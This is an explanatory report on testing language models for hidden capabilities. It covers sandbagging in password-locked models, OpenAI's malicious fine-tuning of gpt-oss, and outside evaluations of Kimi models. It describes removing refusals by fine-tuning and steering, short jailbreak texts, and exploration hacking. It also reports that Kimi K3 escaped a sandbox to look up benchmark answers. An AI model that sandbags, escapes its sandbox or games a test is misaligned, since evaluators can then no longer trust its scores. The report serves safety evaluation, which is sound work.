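A higher score after fine-tuning may mean that the training uncovered a skill or that it taught one. Cedar's reasoning score rose to 92%, close to the 90% it reached with the password, so the training almost certainly uncovered a skill. Baobab had no hidden skill but still gained 70 points at tic-tac-toe. The opponent in that test always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in its one training example. One example is therefore enough to teach a model a repetitive task. This is less of a worry for a test with hundreds of different questions.

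Some gains lie between these two explanations. A model that hides nothing may still score below its best because it misuses a tool or formats its answers wrongly, and training can fix those errors too. Training raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 36 points, but its password unlocked only 13. Some of the remaining gain may have come from repairing damage that the red team's training had apparently done to the model, since even with the password, Oak scored well below the original Llama.

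*Evaluation-Conditioned Trojan Attack*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, reports results that are similarly hard to interpret. It studies an attack in which someone tampers with an open-weight model so that it does badly on benchmarks. Across 15 models and six benchmarks, brief fine-tuning restored between 64% and 142% of the original performance. A model that scored 50% before the attack would then score between 32% and 71% after fine-tuning. A score at the bottom of that range could mean that the skill was partly lost or is still partly hidden. At the top, the model did better than before the attack, so fine-tuning must have done more than reverse it.

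Under Greenblatt and colleagues' rule of thumb for prompts, a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the capability itself. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. With fine-tuning, it is much harder to say at what point the training examples supply the capability instead of bringing it out.

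### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator suspects a model that scores 35% on a biology test. After a short course of fine-tuning it scores 70%. The evaluator gives the same training to a control, a similar model believed to be honest, and its score rises from 62% to 70%. (All these numbers are invented.)

The suspect model gained 35 points and the control gained 8. If the training taught both models equally, about 8 of the suspect model's points came from teaching or better test technique, and sandbagging is a reasonable explanation for the other 27.

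However, the suspect had more room to improve. The control got 38% of the questions wrong at first, and training removed 8 points of that, or 21% of its errors. Removing the same share of the suspect's errors would have raised its score by about 14 points (0.21 × 65), which leaves 21 points unexplained instead of 27. The excess is still large, but its size depends on whether we assume that training adds the same number of points to both models or removes the same share of their errors, and the evaluator can't check that assumption with two models.

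A more serious problem is that both models finished at 70%. This could mean that the suspect had been hiding the control's level of skill, or that the training brings any competent model to about 70%, even one that knew little biology. The real tic-tac-toe scores fit the second explanation, since Baobab gained 70 points even though it was honest, while Llama 8B gained 3.

The comparison therefore supports a suspicion of sandbagging and would justify more testing, but it doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging. How far to trust the comparison depends mostly on the control. The best control would be the model that the suspect was made from, which exists for both Cedar and Oak. On the reasoning test, Cedar gained 17 points and the original Llama model gained 2. The difference of 15 points is exactly what Cedar's password unlocked. On the hacking exercises, Oak gained 36 points and its original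 model gained 6, but the difference of 30 is more than twice the 13 points that Oak's password unlocked. So even an ideal control can mislead, and Taylor and colleagues think it unlikely that a real auditor would have an equally capable model known to be honest.

### Better controls

The evaluator in the example could add a control that starts at 35% because it really lacks the capability. If the same training also takes this model to 70%, the suspect's rise is little evidence of sandbagging. If it reaches only 45%, sandbagging becomes much more likely. The evaluator could also password-lock a copy of the honest control so that it too scores 35%, and see whether training raises its score as quickly as it raised the suspect's.

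Another approach is to train on material that can't teach the model the answers. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on the weak model's answers, which were no better than what the locked models already produced. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The researchers treated this as a quirk of how they had locked the models, but in a real investigation it would be hard to argue that the training had taught the model the answers. If scores didn't rise, that would be little evidence that the model had no hidden capability, because training on poor answers may reinforce its pretense of being weak.

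Evaluators can apply the same idea by training a model on one subject and testing it on another. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, though the question could hardly have taught it to hack. But the method missed Oak, which sandbagged only on those exercises, and it can make honest models look as if they are sandbagging. Training the honest Llama 8B on one coding example raised its reasoning score by 10 points, as much as training it on a reasoning example did.

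Evaluators can also add random noise to a model's weights instead of training them, as Taylor and colleagues did. The noise might disrupt sandbagging, but it can't teach the model the task. The best score under noise was on average 9% above the starting score on tasks where a model was sandbagging, and 4% above it on tasks where the model wasn't. Results varied too much for this method to identify a sandbagging model reliably.

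Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, had more success by moving one component of a model's activations to about the value it has when the model answers honestly. Across eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance, as much as fine-tuning did. Even when fitted on school science questions, the method brought out hazardous knowledge that the model was withholding on WMDP. School science doesn't teach that material, so this is good evidence that the method uncovered knowledge the model already had. But the right component depends on how the sandbagging arose, which the evaluator of a real model may not know.

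*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also checks whether an intervention barely changes accuracy when the model is answering honestly. An intervention that raises scores only when a model is sandbagging is unlikely to be teaching it anything. These methods need access to a model's internals, and *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that an evaluator who has the weights can already use fine-tuning.

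### Removing sandbagging without proving it

Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers put less effort into detecting sandbagging and train it away by fine-tuning models on the test task before measuring dangerous capabilities. Every sandbagging model in their game scored at least as well as it did with its password after fine-tuning on one correct example. It does no harm if fine-tuning also improves an honest model, because the aim is to find out the most a model can do.

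This makes sense for an open-weight model, whose users can run the same training. With a closed model that customers can't fine-tune, a hidden skill is more worrying than a taught one, because the right prompt might unlock it. Accusing a developer of rigging a test also requires evidence that something was hidden.

The recommendation also depends on having correct answers to train on, and there may be none for open-ended research or tasks beyond human experts. Reinforcement learning is an alternative, but a model could defeat it by consistently performing so badly that there is no good behavior to reinforce, which is called exploration hacking. A model might also perform well when it detects training and sandbag otherwise. Password-locked models don't resist training in these ways, so the ease of unlocking them is weak evidence that fine-tuning would work on a model that does.

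## OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss before its release

Taylor and colleagues advised developers to fine-tune a model on the test task before measuring its dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had already done something similar before it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. These open-weight models have about 117 billion and 21 billion weights, and OpenAI released them with a study of how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that determined attackers will modify the released version. They therefore attacked the model themselves, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

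OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Besides this absolute risk, OpenAI wanted to know the marginal risk, meaning whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, but the researchers didn't fine-tune for it because gpt-oss was far from High in that area and they expected fine-tuning to change little.

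### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker can retrain gpt-oss extensively but can't build a comparable model from scratch, since anyone who could would not need gpt-oss.

That limit exists mainly because the attacker lacks the expertise to spend a seven-figure budget well. OpenAI reports in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum.

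The assumption leaves out some plausible actors. METR (2025), a research organisation that reviewed the study's methods, gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the improved weights. Less skilled people could then build on a model they could not have made themselves. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider such cases.

### Removing refusals, then adding skill

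In the first stage, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. In the auditing game, by contrast, the blue team's training against refusals had lowered scores on most tasks. OpenAI used the same training system as for its own reasoning models, which may have helped.

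In the second stage, the researchers trained a biology version of the model to search the web while working on biology problems. They trained a cybersecurity version on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver finds a hidden string by exploiting a deliberately vulnerable program. They blocked websites that contained solutions so that the model couldn't look them up.

The table compares the fine-tuned versions with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, and with the competing open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, supplied one group of tests.

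| Test | What the model has to do | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about biological threats | Lower | Level with all three, within the noise |
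| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Answer questions on pathogens, virology and laboratory methods | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag | Exploit vulnerable programs | Lower | Not compared |
| Network ranges, no hints | Attack a simulated network in several steps | Both 0% | Not compared |

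### Where the biology gains came from

The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it did better than the human experts, who scored roughly 20%. Testing only the released model on those questions would have revealed nothing about what it knew. The fine-tuned model still scored below the expert benchmark on ProtocolQA, even though the researchers had trained it specifically to debug laboratory procedures.

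Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to web browsing. Both are probably available to attackers much poorer than the attacker they imagined. People had already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, and OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to browse before releasing it. A cheaper attack might therefore come close to the scores in the table. Using more computing power at test time, by generating many answers and taking the most common one, didn't improve results on the Tacit Knowledge questions.

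### Why the cybersecurity version barely improved

On the professional capture-the-flag challenges, fine-tuning raised the score by less than the error bars. OpenAI reports in the model card that the fine-tuned version came within three percentage points of o3. On the network ranges, every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that the models had some success with hints, but according to the model card, no model solved any range even with them.

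A flat score could mean that the model had little room to improve or that the training was inadequate. Wallace and colleagues favour the first explanation. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Many failures had little to do with security, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning promising approaches. The model had already been trained extensively in such general skills, so a little more practice on security exercises was unlikely to fix these failures. Other methods, including training on successful solutions from another model, added no more than four points.

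The second explanation is still possible. The training set had only 264 challenges and no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The researchers also used simple tools, although others had got better results by dividing the work among several agents. OpenAI describes the cybersecurity scores as probable lower bounds. Despite its title, the study found the worst case that one team could produce, and a better attacker might do more.

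An attacker can also simply keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimate the percentage of challenges that a model would solve at least once in *k* attempts with this formula:

pass@*k* = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α))

Here *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α accounts for the fact that a model often repeats its mistakes. At α = 1 the attempts are independent. Suppose *p* is 0.1. A hundred independent attempts would then almost certainly include a success. If α is 0.5, the hundred attempts are worth only ten independent ones, and the figure drops to 65%. (These values are invented.)

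The researchers fitted the curve to the scores for gpt-oss and estimated that it would take 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws may be able to make that many attempts, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

### Was the fine-tuned model below the High level?

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues say that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

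In biology, OpenAI's argument depends largely on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most of the company's own tests, which suggests that gpt-oss is also below High. This would be convincing if o3 were far below the High threshold, but METR describes o3 as close to it, and the two models performed about equally on SecureBio's tests. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had also reported that it was treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

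The laboratory tests were therefore very important. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline in every one of OpenAI's four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA. An outside reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests missed.

How worrying the results look also depends on which expert baseline OpenAI uses. On the Tacit Knowledge test, every model beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80% that experts achieve if their most common answer counts as the group's answer.

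METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High and a justification for them. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it set them. Outsiders can see how gpt-oss compares with o3, but they can't check whether gpt-oss is below High.

OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps novices, but most of the tests are harmless proxies that compare a model's answers with those of experts. A model might diagnose a failed experiment correctly and still be unable to guide a beginner through a long project. It might also help a beginner in ways these tests don't measure.

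### The comparison with other open-weight models

Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss may add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models and that its marginal risk is small. They did not fine-tune the rival models, which sounds like a serious flaw. To see its effect, let *G*₁ be the score of gpt-oss after fine-tuning, and let *R*₀ and *R*₁ be a rival's scores before and after the same treatment. The researchers measured

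*G*₁ − *R*₀,

but the added capability available to an attacker is

*G*₁ − *R*₁.

Competent fine-tuning should leave the rival at least as capable as before, so *R*₁ is at least as large as *R*₀ and the measured gap is at least as large as the real one. If anything, then, leaving the rival without fine-tuning overstates gpt-oss's margin, and the finding that the margin is small still holds. Wallace and colleagues similarly say that most differences in set-up should favour their model.

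The possibility that OpenAI didn't bring out gpt-oss's full capability is harder to dismiss. A better attacker would raise *G*₁, and if gpt-oss responds to training better than its rivals do, the real gap could be larger than the measured one. Wallace and colleagues mention that further training on biology documents filtered out of the original data might produce more gains.

Scores also don't measure convenience. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. If a rival model with the same scores needs several, gpt-oss makes the capability available to more people. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use and of fine-tuning could affect marginal risk, but they compare the models only by score.

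### How small steps add up

Developers could measure marginal risk perfectly and still justify a dangerous series of releases. Suppose they agree to publish any model that scores at most 4 points above the best open-weight model on some test. In this invented example, the best model now scores 30%, and experts believe 60% would be dangerous. If each release uses the full allowance, the eighth reaches 62%, and each of the eight developers can truthfully say that they added little. In general, with a starting score of *c* and an allowance of *d*, the *n*th release can reach *c* + *nd*, so the rule doesn't limit the total increase.

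Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could reach High or beyond without any obvious jump, so they advise developers to consider absolute risk too. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai say they want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold for release.

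OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Partway through the study, other developers released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI found competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. SecureBio had finished its analysis before those releases, so in its tests, gpt-oss is still 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model. The conclusion that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the field therefore depended partly on timing.

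OpenAI's reasoning about marginal risk was still sound, because Kimi K2 would have remained available even if OpenAI had held back gpt-oss. But if gpt-oss had come out first, the developer of Kimi K2 could have used the same argument. A fixed limit on absolute risk would stop developers from justifying releases this way indefinitely. OpenAI did apply such a limit, so the objection doesn't defeat its whole argument. But the limit is secret, so nobody outside the company can tell how many more small increases in risk it would take for a model to cross it.

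All these comparisons date from August 2025, and newer models have made them outdated. Wallace and colleagues found that every model they evaluated was well below High in cybersecurity. A year later, Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the weights of its open-weight GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At the same time, it published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, as eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports.

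Biology scores from 2026 are also high. Meta's safety report on the closed model Muse Spark lists scores of 47% to 52% for several closed models on SecureBio's virology test, on which human experts average 22%. Those scores aren't directly comparable with the ones for gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues used only the questions without images. Still, o3 is no longer a good stand-in for frontier models, so it's not much reassurance if a new model scores below it.

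The estimate for gpt-oss itself can also go out of date, because OpenAI can't recall the weights and attackers can now use training methods and tools that didn't exist in 2025.

### What outsiders reviewed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. It gave them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and tests, and a one-hour session with the researchers. The results they saw came from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI then considered their comments when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss.

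OpenAI accepted only recommendations that proposed better elicitation or additional tests, concerned catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 working days using data the company could obtain. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea or whether the thresholds were valid.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations, 17 of them from METR. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. According to METR, OpenAI counts 9 of METR's 17 as adopted. METR's own table shows 8, probably because METR considers its request for clear criteria only partly met. Several of the changes improved the evidence. OpenAI replaced a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance and added TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures the models could not have seen online. It also reported refusals separately from wrong answers and stated its assumptions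 about attackers.

OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. It kept ProtocolQA, and it chose not to rerun every test with a method that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little benefit. It also declined to count refusals by closed models as failures and test how far an open-weight model could fill the gaps. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its harmless proxy questions, so the comparison would reveal little. That is probably true, but the low refusal rate is a weakness of the proxy questions. An attacker might choose an open-weight model precisely because it can be made to stop refusing, and questions that closed models rarely refuse can't measure that advantage.

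Besides reviewing the method, SecureBio tested the fine-tuned model, in some cases by hand. According to OpenAI's summary, SecureBio found the model generally better than an unmodified DeepSeek R1-0528 but below o3 in reliability and depth. The model's average scores were level with o3's. SecureBio's finding may be less favourable because the summary also covers longer tasks and manual testing.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says it changed no conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a passage about how the draft and the published paper differed on the criteria for High. METR's review improved the experiment, but it couldn't give the public an independent judgement on the release.

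### What other developers report

OpenAI's study looks more impressive when compared with what other developers have published. In an October 2025 survey, Casper and colleagues picked the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, among those that had released foundation models that year. They looked at each organisation's most downloaded model and found published tampering tests only for gpt-oss. The other nine included Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. To the researchers' knowledge, no other frontier open-weight model had come with reports of adversarial fine-tuning before release.

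Six of the ten developers said something about removing unsafe material from training data, but none mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages for safety. Casper and colleagues also checked several image and video generators commonly used to make deepfakes, and again found no tampering evaluations.

In their survey, Casper and colleagues graded only how much developers' documents disclosed about each safeguard, not the quality of the work. They also chose models by popularity, so the missing tests don't all matter equally. An untested model with eight billion weights is less worrying than an untested one near the frontier. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that even the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ too much in capability and risk to evaluate as one group.

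The gap does weaken the marginal-risk argument for later releases, however. OpenAI used Qwen3 as one of its baselines, and Qwen3's documentation contains no tampering evaluation. If developers justify their releases by comparison with one another's models, someone must first measure what those models can do after fine-tuning.

OpenAI concluded that the worst-case estimate from its gpt-oss study also applied to gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open-weight models for classifying content. These models are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, trained without additional biology or cybersecurity data. The conclusion is reasonable, since an attacker would be starting from a very similar model.

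The evidence on the main open-weight releases of 2026 is thinner. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners before Z.ai published the model's weights. A researcher at Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI and Z.ai call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release in their framework. They also present GLM-5.3 there as an example of staged access, but don't say in the framework whether its evaluation included fine-tuning.

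Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under a permissive licence in August 2026 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under preparedness. That list doesn't establish whether Meta tested a version modified as an attacker might modify it, or only the version it released. Outsiders evaluated Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, when its weights were already public. Neither release is therefore a confirmed second example of what OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

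## The outside evaluation of Kimi K2.5 after its release

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, released the weights of Kimi K2.5 in early 2026 without a safety evaluation. Outside researchers published their own in April, titled *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*. According to summaries of the study, K2.5 refused 100% of the harmful requests in one test before fine-tuning and 5% afterward. The fine-tuning reportedly took about ten hours of work and cost less than $500 in computing, and the model kept most of its capability.

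For its gpt-oss study, OpenAI had assumed an attacker with a computing budget at least 2,000 times as large, but an attacker with a much smaller budget could probably have achieved most of the biology gains in that study.

The reported cost is plausible. Someone who ran a separate experiment on K2.5 paid about $18 an hour to rent enough hardware to run the model, spent $650 in all, and guessed that a second attempt would cost at most $150. Neither figure includes the time needed to learn the techniques, so work that takes a specialist ten hours could take a beginner weeks.

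A beginner may not need to modify a model, though, because someone else can do it and publish the result. A pilot benchmark of terrorist misuse tested 27 models in 2026, including two modified open-weight models whose safeguards other people had already removed. Anyone could download these two from ordinary model-sharing sites, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests.

### What the refusal figures leave out

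K2.5 refused every request in the test before fine-tuning, so the requests were probably blatant. Refusing blatant requests is weak evidence that a model would refuse disguised ones. In the terrorism pilot, models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. The fall in K2.5's refusal rate from 100% to 5% may therefore overstate how much tampering helps an attacker, who could perhaps have got some of the same answers from the original model by asking differently.

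A later Kimi model shows how large this effect can be. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4% when the same short text was added to each request. Fine-tuning could hardly have lowered refusals further, so tampering with a model like this is more useful for measuring or increasing its capabilities than for showing that its refusals are weak.

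The 5% figure also doesn't show how good the answers were, since even a nonsensical answer counts as compliance. Answers that mix refusal and compliance can also be miscounted as refusals. In the terrorism pilot, 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% began by refusing but then supplied the content. A grader that read only the opening of each response would have put the refusal rate at 72%.

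Evidence that the modified K2.5 kept its general capability makes it less likely that its answers are nonsense, but a model can be good at coding and mathematics and still give wrong answers about pathogens. If the modified model answers 95% of harmful requests and a hypothetical 40% of those answers are correct and useful, it helps with 38% of the requests (0.95 × 0.40). That figure still would not measure the marginal risk, because some of the same help is available elsewhere.

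### Political bias was easier to remove than refusals

The person who spent $650 on K2.5 had been studying AI safety for only about a month. The experiment used steering, which changes a model's activations but not its weights, to try to remove the model's refusals and its bias towards the Chinese Communist Party.

Steering reduced the share of biased answers to politically sensitive questions in English from around half to 7%. This may understate the effect, because many of the remaining failures were refusals to help with illegal acts such as sabotage, which a model might refuse regardless of any political bias. Steering worked much less well on political bias in Chinese, and on refusals.

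The experimenter suggests that the developer deliberately added the English bias with a small amount of training on top of the rest. Chinese-language text may contain the bias throughout, so the model would have absorbed it from the start. Refusals may have several sources, including direct training to refuse and a more general tendency to be nice. This explanation is a reasonable guess, but the experiment didn't test it. The steering methods may also have been better at finding one kind of behaviour than another.

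K2.5 answered the harmful questions in detail once the experimenter combined steering with manipulated prompts, although the check for long, detailed answers covered only 16 of the 200 questions. Fine-tuning reportedly removed nearly all of K2.5's refusals, but an evaluator who tried only steering might have concluded that they were fairly robust. A model's resistance to one kind of tampering is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another, and evaluators who report a failed attack should say how many other kinds they tried.

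### The government assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot began offering its next major model, Kimi K3, as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. Their preliminary assessment, published on 23 July, covers only hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

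The evaluation included two tests of cyberattack ability. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

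| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed | – | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

K3 was clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking a month earlier, and clearly behind the best closed models. It completed the full attack in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an attacker on a real network would probably do worse.

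The institutes also combine test results into an overall rating, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task:

odds ratio = 10^(difference in rating / 400)

If one model solves half the tasks, a model rated 400 points higher would solve about 91% of them, since its odds of success would be 10 to 1 instead of 1 to 1. The institutes give K3's rating a wider margin of error because it comes only from ExploitBench, while the other models' ratings combine results from several areas of hacking.

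The evaluators switched off the system-level safeguards of the American closed models to measure their full capabilities. Those safeguards remain on in the public versions. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The gap between 17 and 28.5 steps is therefore a fair comparison of skill, but a poor guide to what a malicious customer could get from each model. Such a customer might find K3 more useful than a stronger model that refuses.

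### What a tampering test would have added

The assessment reports no tampering attacks on K3. Moonshot had not yet released the weights when the institutes first published the assessment, and the institutes say that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of tests. The weights were public by the time they updated the assessment on 12 August, but the updated version still contains no results from a modified model.

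Removing K3's refusals would probably have changed the hacking scores very little, because the model was already attempting the tasks, as gpt-oss had in OpenAI's study. A biology test might have gone differently, because if K3's refusals are as easy to remove as K2.5's, scores from the unmodified model could badly understate what an attacker could learn from it.

Further training on hacking tasks would instead have tested how much better K3 could become. Moonshot itself later provided some evidence on this when it announced K3.1 Pro in October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with substantially more computing power spent on post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on a vast body of text. K3 had solved 33.3% of tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws. K3.1 Pro solved 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot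 releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

Nobody has independently checked these scores, and they can't be compared directly with ExploitBench scores. Moonshot also has far more money and expertise than most attackers. Still, if the scores are roughly right, K3's results in July showed little about how good a model someone could build from the same weights. The extra training may have taught the model a new skill instead of uncovering one it already had, but either would help an attacker.

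It also weakens an argument in Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, published a week after K3 came out. The column accepted that users could strip the safeguards from Chinese open models but said the models didn't yet seem capable enough to do much damage. That judgement was about the models as released, and three months later Moonshot reported a much more capable model.

### Cutting hacking data from K3.1 Pro

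Moonshot removed hacking-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding skills, a precaution that tampering could test directly. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A similar version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test, 9.5 percentage points more than the released model.

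By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%. The cuts therefore took K3.1 Pro from above this rival open model to below it, which supports a claim of low marginal risk. But the margin is thin. If fine-tuning restored half of the lost 9.5 points, K3.1 Pro would score 85.75% and draw level with DeepSeek's model. (Fine-tuning might improve DeepSeek's model too, so a proper comparison would modify both.)

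Fine-tuning might restore part of the loss, because K3.1 Pro started from K3, and leaving hacking data out of later training doesn't remove what K3 had already learned. General coding practice may also have improved its hacking, which would explain why the model with the cuts still did so much better than K3. An evaluator could briefly fine-tune K3.1 Pro on hacking tasks and see how quickly its score approached 90.5%. The cuts would offer little protection if a few examples were enough, but Moonshot would have a much better case that they worked if recovery required a large and expensive dataset.

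The 81% is the unmodified model's score, and the 0.3% compliance rate that Struppek and colleagues measured is how often the model agrees to help. Neither figure shows whether the model's hacking can be improved. Every attempt to improve a model's hacking could fail, and the model could still be easy to persuade to use the skill it has.

### What outsiders can change once the weights are public

Besides tampering with public weights, outsiders can check whether the model behaves differently away from the developer's servers. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a little-known one-person audit, compared Moonshot's filtered service with the official weights hosted elsewhere without that filter. The comparison is useful, but the model's reasoning mode was on in Moonshot's service and off in the other set-up, so a difference between the results could come from either change.

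The American security company Frontier Security found that K3 could get out of a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, from the UK AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. Constantin reports that K3 did so to find a benchmark's answers online. A model that can look up answers may score higher than its ability warrants, and an evaluator who has just fine-tuned it might mistake the increase for a recovered skill.

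After a release, outsiders can publish a warning, and the developer can respond by changing its hosted service or its next model, but neither can alter the copies people have already downloaded. The developer can also publish corrected weights, which honest users may adopt, but attackers have no reason to use them. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot released K3 under a custom licence that lets third parties run it on their own infrastructure. A licence can give a company grounds to sue people who misuse the model, if it can identify them, but it doesn't change what the weights can do.

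Even the fixes that remain possible depend on the developer's cooperation. The security company Mindgard found in July that it could get around the safeguards of two other Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, using prompts alone. It emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again about a week later and published its findings on 12 September. Mindgard says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC had asked Moonshot for comment, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian report of a BBC story. Moonshot told the BBC that it valued outside contributions and was in discussions with Mindgard. It also said its model had generally refused such requests at a high rate in internal tests.

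That reply doesn't contradict Mindgard's finding. K3.1 Pro also refused nearly all direct requests but complied with nearly all of them when the testers added a few lines of text. Mindgard did not show that the dangerous answers it obtained would work in practice.

Testing a model after release can still help people defend against it. If an evaluation shows that a modified model can exploit a certain kind of flaw, software companies can look for that flaw in their own products. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a warning from the UK AI Security Institute that defenders have only a short window before today's most advanced hacking capabilities may become available without the same safeguards.

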